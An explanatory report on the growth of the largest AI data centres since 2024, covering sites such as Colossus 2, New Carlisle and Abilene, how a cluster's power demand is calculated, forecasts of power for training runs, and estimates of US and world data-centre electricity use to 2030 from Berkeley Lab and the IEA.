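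The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a data-centre model based partly on satellite images, but the public can't inspect it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI publishes its methods, though the Federation notes that they don't explain in detail how to read the images. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30–79%. Most of the rest is probably in smaller sites, because Epoch AI prioritises the largest ones in its search. It could still have missed a very large site outside the United States.

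### The record since 2024

Epoch AI's estimates give the following record holders since xAI brought the first Colossus online.

| Date | Site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1, Tennessee | xAI | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 370,000 |
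| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

In June 2026, before the last two entries, Epoch AI calculated that the record had doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. The first and last rows give a similar rate, with capacity rising 14.75-fold in just under 27 months, or doubling every 6.9 months. The rate depends somewhat on the end point because capacity arrives in large steps. The doubling time is 6.2 months if the period ends in mid-June 2026, just after Colossus 2 took the record, and 7.5 months if it ends in early November, before Colossus 2's latest expansion. When Epoch AI randomly varied its data to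 allow for errors, most results showed annual growth of 2.3 to 5.1 times, or a doubling every five to ten months.

The leading AI supercomputer's computing power has grown faster than the earlier trend implied. Starting from Colossus in March 2025, Pilz and colleagues extrapolated that the leading system would reach 500,000 H100-equivalents and 600 MW in June 2026, then one million H100-equivalents and 1 GW in June 2027. Colossus 2 passed one million H100-equivalents in June 2026, a year early. It had about 440,000 chips at that point, compared with 300,000 in the extrapolation.

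Part of the difference comes from what each source counts. Epoch AI treats buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. A record-holding site may therefore contain several AI supercomputers by the stricter definition of Pilz and colleagues. Several companies may also use the same site. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. A developer may therefore have much less than the largest site's full capacity available for a single model.

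The highest IT power of any AI supercomputer has doubled every ten months, Epoch AI estimates. It rose from 237 MW at Google's Papillion site in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026. Calculating from only the August 2024 figure and November's 1,246 MW gives a slower doubling, of nearly twelve months, because Papillion was well above the fitted trend.

Compute has grown faster than power mostly because chips have become more efficient, as in the years before 2025. Doubling every seven months multiplies compute by 3.3 a year, and doubling every ten months multiplies power by 2.3, so compute per megawatt must have risen by roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the same rate of improvement for AI hardware generally. In October 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, with 321 MW, overtook New Carlisle as the site with the most compute, although New Carlisle could draw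 398 MW. In November 2026 New Carlisle still had more power than OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, but about a fifth less compute. Amazon uses its own Trainium chips at its sites, including New Carlisle, while Abilene has newer Nvidia chips.

### How quickly companies build

According to Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025*, Colossus 1 came online in 122 days with an initial grid connection of only 8 MW and got most of its electricity from on-site gas turbines.

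Colossus 2 was much larger. Land clearing began beside an existing building on 28 February 2025. By September, satellite images showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW, and the first cluster was running in October. A second followed in April 2026. In mid-June the site reached 946 MW of IT power, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion including buildings and land. Including cooling and electrical losses, its total power demand would then have been well over 1 GW. Construction to that point had taken between 15 and 16 months, while xAI had planned for 12.

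In November 2025 Epoch AI calculated that large American sites would take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW of facility power. These build times are approximate. Epoch AI usually assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, the typical time needed to install and connect the equipment, and sets a later date if images show no cooling or power supply by then. A site may also have passed 1 GW some time before a new image or permit shows it.

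The same November 2025 analysis predicted that five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026: New Carlisle in January, Colossus 2 in February, Fairwater Atlanta in March, Prometheus in May and Abilene in July. Epoch AI's later estimates of IT power, converted to facility power using its standard ratios, imply that New Carlisle reached 1 GW by March, Colossus 2 by June and Abilene around the start of November. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta were at about 0.8 GW in late November. The companies were therefore building at close to the predicted scale but several months late. The forecast for the largest site was more accurate. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and it had slightly more.

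### The plans of 2024 and the sites of 2026

In March 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a supercomputer called Stargate for 2028, which would need up to 5 GW of power and cost as much as $100 billion. No site of that size exists. In 2025, OpenAI reused the name for a programme with other partners to spend up to $500 billion on many sites over four years. At the first site, in Abilene, OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns.

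On 1 November 2026, Abilene reached its full planned size, with 824 MW of IT power and about a million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates its cost at $31.2 billion, about a third of the sum reported for the original Stargate. Only Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW, and New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW, could draw more power. Prometheus was next at 676 MW, followed by Fairwater Atlanta at 636 MW. AI supercomputers have therefore reached 1 GW, the lower end of the 1–5 GW range reported in 2024, about two years early.

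More capacity is under construction. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* includes planned sites only if building has started and the company has a good chance of finishing. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is the largest by final size, at 2,263 MW of IT power. Its first phase was running by April 2026, and the whole site is expected to be finished in the second quarter of 2028. New Carlisle should grow to 1,925 MW by 2028 and Colossus 2 to 1,531 MW in 2027. A Stargate site in New Mexico, planned at 1,750 MW, and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, at 1,632 MW, had no chips running in November 2026. Even with cooling included, none of these sites would come near 5 GW by 2028.

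These dates and sizes have already changed. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft to finish Fairwater Wisconsin by September 2027, and expected that site and Hyperion each to have the equivalent of 5 million H100s on completion. By June 2026 it expected Hyperion to have the equivalent of 3.7 million at the start of 2028. On 30 October it cut the projected size of a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million to less than 2.3 million.

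Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when Cedar Rapids and Hyperion would bring the record back to its trend. Now that Cedar Rapids has been reduced, the return to trend depends mainly on Hyperion. If the record grew from 1,475,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, it would be doubling about every ten months, noticeably slower than the pace since 2024.

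The newest proposals are even larger. SpaceX has requested 6 GW of power in Arizona, more than twice the planned IT power of Fairwater Wisconsin. A request costs far less than a data centre, so it belongs in a separate category from sites that are operating or under construction. The original Stargate was once a proposal of similar size.

### Horinger and Chinese sites

The largest sites in Epoch AI's database are nearly all American. Its researchers studied Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, to see what a Chinese company could build with Chinese chips. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building started operating in June 2025 with 19,000 H100-equivalents. Two more followed in May and August 2026, bringing the total to 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The researchers judged when each building was running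 partly from blurred colours on the cooling fans, which indicate movement. They also saw water vapour above the towers at the first building.

On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Horinger had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which then had 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 expanded later that month, leaving Horinger with about 5.5% of its capacity. Horinger has about 14% of Colossus 2's IT power, so electricity accounts for only part of the gap. Each megawatt at Horinger supports about 480 H100-equivalents, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2. Huawei's Ascend chips perform less computation per watt than Nvidia's best chips, which US export controls keep out of China.

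Horinger is smaller than Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, which had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's June estimates. One in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, had 280,000 by the same estimates. Coverage of China remains thin, and Chinese companies may spread their chips over more sites than American ones do. But Horinger itself is likely to fall further behind. Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 4% of Hyperion's projected capacity then.

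## How a cluster's power demand is worked out

Most owners don't publish how much power their clusters need, so analysts usually calculate it from the number of chips:

facility power = number of chips × server power per chip × PUE

Server power per chip covers the chip and its share of the ordinary processors, memory, storage, network cards and fans in the same server. PUE adds cooling and electrical losses. The result is peak power, the most the site would need if every server ran at its maximum.

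### A cluster of 100,000 H100s

Nvidia's 10.2 kW server for eight H100s works out at 1,275 watts for each chip, of which the chip itself takes 700. At a PUE of 1.2, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs:

100,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.2 = 153 MW

The chips account for 70 MW of this, the rest of the servers for 57.5 MW, and cooling and electrical losses for 25.5 MW.

xAI's Colossus had 100,000 H100s in its first phase, with a peak capacity of about 150 MW, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). Epoch AI prepared this study for the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. xAI then doubled the number of chips. Twice 153 MW is 306 MW, and the published figure for the enlarged cluster is 300 MW.

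The second match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Pilz and colleagues seem to have calculated their 300 MW with much the same formula. They multiply the chip's rating by 2.03 to cover the other computing equipment, then by a PUE of 1.10 for 2025, which gives 313 MW for 200,000 chips. EPRI reports separately that xAI expected to draw 300 MW from the grid by autumn 2025. That is better evidence, although a company may arrange for more power than its servers need.

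The formula also leaves out the switches that connect the servers and the computers that manage them. Epoch AI added 14% for such equipment at Colossus 2, and the same allowance here would raise the total to 174 MW. Epoch AI's rule of thumb for the world's whole stock of chips, which multiplies the chips' own rating by 2.5, gives 175 MW. A PUE of 1.2 may be too high, however. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, an update of Berkeley Lab's 2024 study, estimate an average of 1.145 for facilities serving AI equipment, which would lower the original 153 MW to 146 MW. An outsider who knows only the number and type of chips can therefore estimate the demand only roughly, at about 150 MW.

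Pilz and colleagues tested their version of the formula on the systems whose owners had reported a power figure, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the reported and calculated values. This shows that the formula separates large systems from small ones, but the values could still be wrong, since a formula that was always 30% too high could have the same correlation. Some owners also include cooling in the power they report, while others give only IT power.

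### Peak power, average power and annual energy

A cluster seldom draws its peak power for long. Smith and colleagues calculate the average from two levels of power, one for a busy server and one for an idle server:

average power = busy power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation here means how hard the servers work over a year, as a share of their maximum. A server that trains a model without interruption is close to 100%, even if its chips run far below their theoretical speed. Smith and colleagues assume server utilisation of 80% for training and, by 2030, 20% for inference. Inference is lower because companies install enough servers for the busiest hours, and many of those servers are nearly idle at other times. An idle AI server still draws about 20% of its rated power.

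If a server draws 80% of its rated power when busy and 20% when idle, a training cluster that is busy 80% of the time averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% of its rated power. An inference cluster that is busy 20% of the time averages 32%. The table applies these shares to the 100,000 H100s, with a PUE of 1.2 at the peak and 1.145 on average.

| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power of the servers | 127.5 MW | 127.5 MW |
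| Peak facility power | 153 MW | 153 MW |
| Average facility power | 99 MW | 47 MW |
| Energy in a year | 0.87 TWh | 0.41 TWh |

Multiplying the 153 MW peak by the 8,760 hours in a year would give 1.34 TWh, which is about 50% more than the training cluster's annual electricity use and more than three times the inference cluster's. If the training cluster used half of its grid connection on average, as Berkeley Lab assumes, the connection would be about 200 MW. Different documents could therefore correctly list the same chips at 70, 99, 128, 153 or 200 MW.

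The training average is consistent with the little other evidence available. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw around 70% of their rated capacity. For the supercomputers where Pilz and colleagues had both figures, peak power was about 1.5 times the average power during a benchmark test, so the average was about 67% of the peak.

The inference average is much less certain. Industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle servers in commercial use might draw as much as half of their rated power, because operators keep them ready to answer users quickly. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory and a hardware architect at a large chip company support the lower figure of 20%. If idle power and utilisation were both 30%, the inference cluster would average 66 MW instead of 47 MW, with the same chips and peak power.

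### Chip efficiency and the growth of power

If every chip did the same number of calculations per watt, power would grow as fast as compute. Because newer chips do more, the growth in power is:

power growth = growth in computing performance ÷ growth in energy efficiency

Pilz and colleagues found that performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and efficiency by a factor of 1.34, so power should have grown by a factor of 1.87 (2.5 ÷ 1.34). They measured 2.0, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.6 to 2.2. The calculated figure falls within that interval, and it differs from the measured one because the researchers fitted each trend separately. At this rate of efficiency improvement, a system of fixed performance would need about 25% less power each year.

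Efficiency improves in steps, when companies install a new generation of chips. Nvidia's B200, the successor to the H100, is rated at 1,000 watts instead of 700 but does 2.27 times as many calculations a second. That is about 60% more computing per watt, or about 27% a year over the two years between their releases. EPRI puts the B200 at close to 2,000 watts and the H100 at around 1,500 when each chip's share of other equipment is included. A company with 150 MW could therefore run 100,000 H100s or 75,000 B200s, and the B200s would do 1.7 times as much computing. If it bought 100,000 B200s instead, it would get 2.27 times as much computing but need 200 MW. Developers have mostly chosen larger clusters that need more power.

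Estimates of how fast chip efficiency improves over the long run depend on which chips researchers include. EPRI reports a gain of 40% a year for nine widely used AI chips, with a confidence interval of 30–60%, and 26% a year for a broader set of 47 processors. The smaller set probably represents large clusters better, but nine chips is a small sample for measuring a trend. For computers in general, efficiency rose by about 55% a year between 1950 and 2000 and has risen by about 30% a year since.

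One estimate cited by EPRI is that today's type of processor could still become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient before reaching physical limits. Even a 50-fold gain would take about 15 years at 30% a year. Chips can also do more calculations per watt if they use numbers with fewer digits. In theory, moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training would double efficiency.

Savings elsewhere in the data centre are more limited. PUE cannot fall below 1.0, so a site already at 1.1 can cut its power by at most 9% by improving it. Removing all the overhead in the servers would roughly halve the power, which equals two to three years of normal progress in chips. Better software could bring chips closer to their theoretical speed in training, so a developer would need fewer of them for the same run. But EPRI found no clear trend in this direction, partly because larger clusters are harder to use fully.

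Power also tends to grow with spending. EPRI points out that calculations per dollar and per watt improve at similar rates, about 30% and 40% a year, so a dollar's worth of new chips needs roughly as much power as a dollar's worth of old ones. The hardware cost and power of the leading AI supercomputers likewise grew at nearly the same rate between 2019 and 2025.

### The forecast for a single training run

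For one training run, the calculation also has to include time. A developer who takes 200 days over a run instead of 100 needs half as many chips at once. The run then has half the peak power but uses the same amount of energy. EPRI therefore divides by the growth in duration as well:

growth in a run's power = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × duration growth)

Compute grows fourfold a year, while efficiency grows by 40% and run duration by 26%. Power therefore grows each year by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or about 2.3. This is close to the annual factor of 2.2 that EPRI measured for the largest runs since 2018.

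Training runs cannot keep getting longer at that rate. GPT-4 reportedly took 90 to 100 days to train and Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 90, while xAI may have spent about 120 days on Grok 3. Researchers have calculated that no run should last more than 14 or 15 months, because a competitor who started later, with better chips and methods, would finish at the same time with a better model. In practice, competition probably keeps runs shorter than that, since developers want to release new models every few months. EPRI assumes that runs will lengthen by only 10–20% a year.

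| Growth per year | Historical estimate | EPRI's assumption to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Energy efficiency | 1.26–1.40× | 1.33–1.52× |
| Duration of a run | 1.26–1.50× | 1.10–1.20× |
| Resulting peak power | 2.2× | 2.2–2.9× |

The higher figure for efficiency allows for a move to 8-bit training. To combine the three assumptions, the researchers drew thousands of random values from the ranges and calculated the growth in power for each set. The median growth was 2.6 times a year, and 80% of the results lay between 2.2 and 2.9.

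EPRI estimates that, as of August 2025, the recent training runs that drew the most power used 100–150 MW. It forecasts 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030. The forecast starts from a fitted trend that stood at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five years of growth at 2.2 times a year multiplies this by 52, giving 4 GW, and growth at 2.9 times a year multiplies it by 205, giving 16 GW. Grok 3's cluster had already reached 150 MW, and starting from that figure would almost double the forecast. But a record run is likely to lie above the trend, so the fitted value is the safer starting point.

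The method's main weakness is that it treats duration and compute as independent. If runs stop getting longer, developers could build larger clusters to compensate, as the higher forecasts assume, or accept slower growth in compute. If a run's power kept growing at the historical 2.2 times a year, with efficiency and duration in the middle of EPRI's ranges, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 4.2. EPRI acknowledges this and presents the historical rate as a more conservative forecast. It defends the higher one by arguing that compute has grown steadily through many changes in the industry.

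The lower half of the range seems more likely. In data from Pilz and colleagues, the power demand of leading AI supercomputers, which developers need for such runs, has only about doubled each year. EPRI also considers the highest growth rates less achievable, and it does not model whether suppliers could deliver the electricity. Outsiders cannot check the forecast against 2026 training runs because developers publish so little about them.

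### A run's power and its site's power

The power of the largest sites is easier to observe, but it doesn't show how much power a single run uses. A run may occupy only part of a site, while the rest serves users or trains smaller models. EPRI gives the example of Amazon's New Carlisle campus, whose planned 2.2 GW could reportedly support one very large run for Anthropic. Amazon could also divide the campus among many tasks if nobody needed a run that large. A run can also use more power than any one site supplies, because it can be spread across several sites. Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area.

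A training run ends after a few months, but the chips cost too much to leave idle, so the owner soon gives them other work. The local utility therefore has to supply a large load more or less continuously, whether or not a frontier model is being trained. A newly opened site is also weak evidence about the models already available to the public, because the first model trained there may not be released for many months.

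Colossus 2 and New Carlisle had both passed 1 GW of IT power by late November 2026. Either site could therefore already have hosted a training run of the size EPRI expected by 2028, if its owner had set aside nearly all the chips for one model.

### Extrapolating to 9 GW

Pilz and colleagues continued their extrapolation of the leading AI supercomputer's power to June 2030. From Colossus's 300 MW in March 2025, they assumed a doubling about every 13 months. The 63 months between the two dates allow for 4.8 doublings:

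300 MW × 2^(63 ÷ 13) = 8.6 GW

They round this to 9 GW, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, because any error in it compounds with every doubling. Doubling every 12 months, which is also within their margin of error, gives 11.4 GW. Doubling every ten months, as Epoch AI found for the largest data centres since mid-2024, gives 23.6 GW, so shortening the doubling time by three months nearly triples the answer. The confidence interval of Pilz and colleagues, growth of 1.6 to 2.2 times a year, gives a range of 3.5 to 19 GW.

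The ten-month figure does not simply correct the 13-month one, because the two are calculated differently. Epoch AI counts whole sites and measures IT power, while Pilz and colleagues measure facility power. Epoch AI's trend also covers only about two years, compared with six. Over such a short period, one large opening just before the end makes the trend look steep, and a few months without one make it look flat.

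Construction plans suggest slower growth for the next two years. Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site to reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, compared with Colossus 2's 1,246 MW in November 2026. That would be a doubling time of about 20 months. If the record kept growing at that pace, it would reach about 5 GW of IT power in mid-2030, or 6 GW with cooling.

This estimate could easily be too low, because a company building as fast as xAI did at Colossus 2 could still start a site in 2027 that holds the record in 2028.

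### Dense racks and sudden swings

AI data centres also use much more power in the same space than older ones do. Operators stack servers in racks, metal frames about the size of a large refrigerator. Between 2020 and 2025 the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold, and the IEA expects a further fourfold increase by 2027. A single rack could then have the same peak demand as 65 households.

Four H100 servers typically share a rack, according to Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications*, for a total of about 41 kW. Newer designs pack the chips more tightly so that they can exchange data over shorter links. Nvidia's NVL72 holds 72 chips in one rack. At 1,000 watts each, the chips alone would need 72 kW, compared with 22 kW for the 32 chips in a rack of H100 servers.

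A rack that draws this much power is hard to cool with air. According to Nvidia, the fans in one H100 server move 1,105 cubic feet of air a minute at 80% speed. Four servers need about 125 cubic metres a minute, roughly the air in a small flat. Liquid cooling instead pumps water or another coolant through plates attached to the chips. For the same rise in temperature, a litre of water absorbs more than 3,000 times as much heat as a litre of air. Liquid cooling also tends to use less energy. Smith and colleagues find the lowest PUEs in data centres that use it for AI servers.

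Dense racks need different wiring too. At a fixed voltage, a rack that draws ten times the power needs ten times the current, and therefore much thicker cables. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current. The IEA reports that AI data centres are moving towards high-voltage direct current, using technology from electric cars and renewable energy.

For the grid, the most unusual feature is how quickly the load changes. In an ordinary data centre, thousands of unrelated tasks start and stop at different times, so their changes in power use largely cancel out. Chips that train one model calculate at the same time, then many of them wait while they exchange results, so their power use rises and falls together. According to the IEA, the server load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than 50% of rated capacity within a second.

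If all 100,000 H100s in the worked example changed their power draw together, a swing of that size would be about 64 MW, equivalent to the average demand of about 53,000 American homes switching off and on again within moments. The cluster's peak of 153 MW and average of 99 MW don't show these swings, so a utility also needs to know how fast the load can change and whether the owner will install batteries to smooth it.

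## How much electricity data centres use, and forecasts to 2030

Nobody publishes complete meter readings for data centres, so even the figures for past years come from models. Company reports cover only part of the total. The IEA (2026) estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used about 110 TWh in 2024, roughly a quarter of the world's data-centre electricity, but it had to infer Amazon's share from the company's water use. Forecasters start from the servers that companies buy, the chips that manufacturers can supply, or the power that developers request from utilities. Their forecasts for 2030 differ widely, partly because some are for energy use and others are for capacity.

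### From server shipments to terawatt-hours

Berkeley Lab has the most detailed model of data-centre electricity use in the United States. The model is "bottom-up", meaning researchers count equipment and calculate how much electricity it uses.

Smith and colleagues begin their calculation with the number of new servers shipped each year, using figures bought from the market-research company IDC. IDC reports 5.9 million servers shipped in 2024 and projects 10.6 million in 2030. Shipments of AI chips rise from just over 7 million to 19 million over the same period. The researchers then assign the chips to servers of different sizes, which gives 1.5 million new servers with AI chips in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2030.

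The next step is the installed base, the number of servers switched on in a given year:

servers in use = last year's servers in use + new shipments − retirements

Smith and colleagues assume that a server with AI chips lasts five years, so the machines delivered in 2025 drop out of the count in 2030. On this basis the country had 30.9 million servers in 2024, including 4.2 million with AI chips. By 2030 it would have 29.6 million conventional servers and nearly 19 million with AI chips.

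To get from each type of server's rated power to its average power, the researchers use the formula for busy and idle time from the previous section. They expect training to account for about 20% of AI servers' power in 2030 and inference for 80%. With utilisation of 80% for training and 20% for inference, the average utilisation is 32%. If a busy server draws 80% of its rated power and an idle one draws 20%, the average is:

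0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.39, or 39% of rated power

Nvidia's 10.2 kW server with eight H100s would therefore average about 4 kW and use 35 MWh a year.

Finally, the researchers multiply the number of servers of each type by their average power and by the 8,760 hours in a year. They add the electricity used by storage and network equipment, then multiply the total by the PUE for each type of data centre. The national average PUE was 1.45 in 2024, and they expect it to fall to 1.36 by 2030 as more computing moves to efficient AI sites.

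This method is less prone to double counting than a tally of proposed data centres, because a developer may propose the same project in three states but will buy the servers only once. However, every step needs an assumption, and the companies that know the true values rarely publish them.

### The 2024 estimate and the 2026 update

In December 2024, Shehabi and colleagues estimated that US data centres had used 176 TWh in 2023, up from 76 TWh in 2018. They projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028. The lower figure combined low assumptions about chip shipments, server use and cooling, and the upper figure combined high ones. Both their estimates and the later update exclude cryptocurrency mining.

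Smith and colleagues published that update in June 2026. They put 2024 consumption at 192 TWh, or 4.7% of US electricity use. Their main forecast, the Reference Case, is 464 TWh in 2028, near the middle of the earlier range, and 649 TWh in 2030. The full range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh.

The researchers also lowered their estimates for past years. Their new figure for 2024 is 14% above their new figure for 2023, which implies about 168 TWh for 2023 instead of 176. They made the change because IDC had reduced its count of the GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024, and because industry experts told them that inference servers were much less busy than they had assumed. The 2024 report had put the utilisation of these servers at 40%. Cutting it to 20% lowers a server's average draw from 44% to 32% of its rated power, by the formula above. The revision is small, but it shows that even the historical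 totals depend on assumed utilisation, for which Smith and colleagues acknowledge there are no verifiable data.

They tested the main assumptions by changing them separately and then together.

| Assumption changed | US data centres in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None (Reference Case) | 649 TWh | |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh | −11% |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh | +2% |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9% |
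| Inference servers busier, and AI servers draw more when idle | 782 TWh | +21% |
| All the low assumptions | 521 TWh | −20% |
| All the high assumptions | 843 TWh | +30% |

The assumptions about inference matter most. The high case raises both the utilisation of inference servers and the power they draw when idle from 20% to 30%. In the formula, these changes raise an AI server's average draw from 39% to 50% of its rated power, an increase of 28%. Total consumption rises by less because AI servers account for only 55% of it. With the same number of servers, the high case would require 133 TWh more electricity each year.

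Smith and colleagues hold server purchases constant, so shorter lifetimes mean that fewer servers are running at any time and estimated electricity use is lower. In practice, companies might replace the servers that fail early.

The total could fall outside the range of 521 to 843 TWh, which is not a confidence interval. Smith and colleagues consider it unlikely that every assumption would err in the same direction, but they do not model technical breakthroughs, a fall in demand for AI or a shortage of grid power. The Reference Case is therefore closer to an estimate of how much electricity the expected servers would use than to a prediction that utilities will be able to supply it.

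Data centres' share of US electricity use is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast total demand grows. Smith and colleagues calculate that 649 TWh would be 11.8% of US electricity use in 2030, and that data centres would account for a third of the growth in demand from 2024. Both figures rely on a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which implies that total US consumption will rise by about a third in six years. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects US growth of nearly 2% a year, with data centres responsible for around half. At that slower rate, 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total.

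### The world total and the share for AI

The IEA also bases its estimates on server shipments, but covers the whole world. Its *Energy demand from AI*, part of an April 2025 report, puts data-centre consumption at 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Consumption reached 485 TWh in 2025. That was 17% more than a year earlier, while total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

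The IEA's central projection, the Base Case, is that data centres will use about 950 TWh in 2030, or 3% of world electricity demand. A year earlier, the agency projected 945 TWh. Technology companies had greatly increased their investment since then, but the IEA left the figure almost unchanged because it also found longer waits for grid connections, turbines and memory chips.

AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, about a third of all data-centre electricity. The IEA expects them to use around 465 TWh in 2030, about half of the total. It defines them as data centres with large numbers of servers that contain AI chips, so its figures include their cooling, storage and ordinary servers. This probably explains why other estimates of AI's share are lower. EPRI cites both RAND, an American research organisation, and the IEA for a share of 15% in 2024, whereas working back from the growth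 of AI-focused data centres in 2025 gives about 25% for 2024. According to Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030*, the researcher Alex de Vries called the IEA's 2025 report "a bit vague" about AI.

The IEA gives three alternatives to the Base Case. In the Lift-Off Case, companies adopt AI faster and suppliers overcome the shortages. In the High Efficiency Case, demand for AI is the same as in the Base Case but software and hardware improve more. The Headwinds Case combines slower adoption with local obstacles and weaker investment. Egan (2026) gives the updated figures in *IEA*, an article for the market-research company Industrial Info Resources.

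| IEA case | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| Base | 945 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| High Efficiency | 868 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | 833 TWh | 942 TWh |

The IEA's 2030 figures run from 12% below its Base Case to 7% above it. Berkeley Lab's range for one country is much wider, but it comes mostly from uncertainty about how servers operate, which the IEA's cases don't test directly. The IEA's narrower range therefore doesn't mean it knows more. The IEA also thinks shortages make very fast growth before 2030 unlikely, so its Lift-Off Case has moved closer to the Base Case.

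The pessimistic Headwinds Case has changed more. In April 2025 the IEA expected consumption in this case to level off at around 700 TWh. Egan's figure for 2035 is about a third higher.

### Where the US and world forecasts conflict

Berkeley Lab's forecast of 649 TWh for the United States in 2030 would be 68% of the 950 TWh the IEA forecasts for the world. The two organisations broadly agree about recent US consumption. For 2024, the IEA put it at 183 TWh and Berkeley Lab at 192 TWh, according to *AI data center energy in 2026*, a comparison by Mytton, a researcher who specialises in data-centre energy. But in 2025 the IEA projected 426 TWh for the United States in 2030, about a third less than Berkeley Lab's forecast.

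Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh for the United States and the world total of 950 TWh can't both be right unless data centres almost stop growing elsewhere, because they leave only about 300 TWh for all other countries. The IEA's 2025 projection has Chinese consumption rising by 175 TWh, or 170%, to nearly 280 TWh, which would leave just over 20 TWh for Europe, Japan and everyone else. Those countries used around 130 TWh in 2024. If Berkeley Lab is right about the United States and the IEA is right about the other countries, the world total would be nearly 1,170 TWh, well above even the Lift-Off Case.

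Part of the conflict comes from custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which cloud companies design for their own use. These made up 27% of the AI chips in Berkeley Lab's data for 2024. IDC estimates only worldwide shipments of these chips and uses the same number for the United States. Smith and colleagues know that this overstates the US total, since Google rents out TPUs in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Hong Kong. They found no data on how many chips are abroad, so they counted them all as being in the United States.

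In their sensitivity test, adding 15% to shipments of custom chips raised consumption in 2030 by 15 TWh, so all custom chips together account for roughly 100 TWh. If a quarter of them were abroad, the US total would fall by only about 25 TWh. Removing all of them would still leave about 550 TWh, far above the IEA's 426 TWh.

Most of the difference must therefore come from the number and power of the other servers. Smith and colleagues also attribute it to the assumptions about shipments. The IEA's projections come from Omdia, another market-research company, and in its Base Case the world adds around 20 GW of servers with AI chips a year by 2030. Berkeley Lab's figures imply that the United States alone would add 24 GW in 2030. In those figures, 4.4 million AI servers are delivered that year, and AI servers draw about 2.1 kW each on average. At 39% of rated power, that means a rating of about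 5.5 kW per server.

US data centres' electricity use will probably fall between the IEA and Berkeley Lab projections. The IEA's may be too low because it was made in early 2025, before the largest increases in investment. Berkeley Lab's may be too high because it leaves out shortages of grid power and includes chips that are abroad. Mytton expects 400 to 600 TWh around the end of the decade and is sceptical of the highest scenarios, because companies have strong financial reasons to improve efficiency.

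### Average load and connection capacity

Many other forecasts are in gigawatts instead of terawatt-hours. Dividing the 649 TWh forecast for American data centres in 2030 by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average load of 74 GW. If data centres use half of their connection capacity on average, as Berkeley Lab assumes, they would need connections for 148 GW. The same forecast could therefore be reported as either figure.

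Neither figure measures how much generating capacity utilities must build. A utility needs less than a gigawatt of new capacity for each gigawatt of connections, because customers don't all reach their maximum demand at once and some data centres will have their own power plants.

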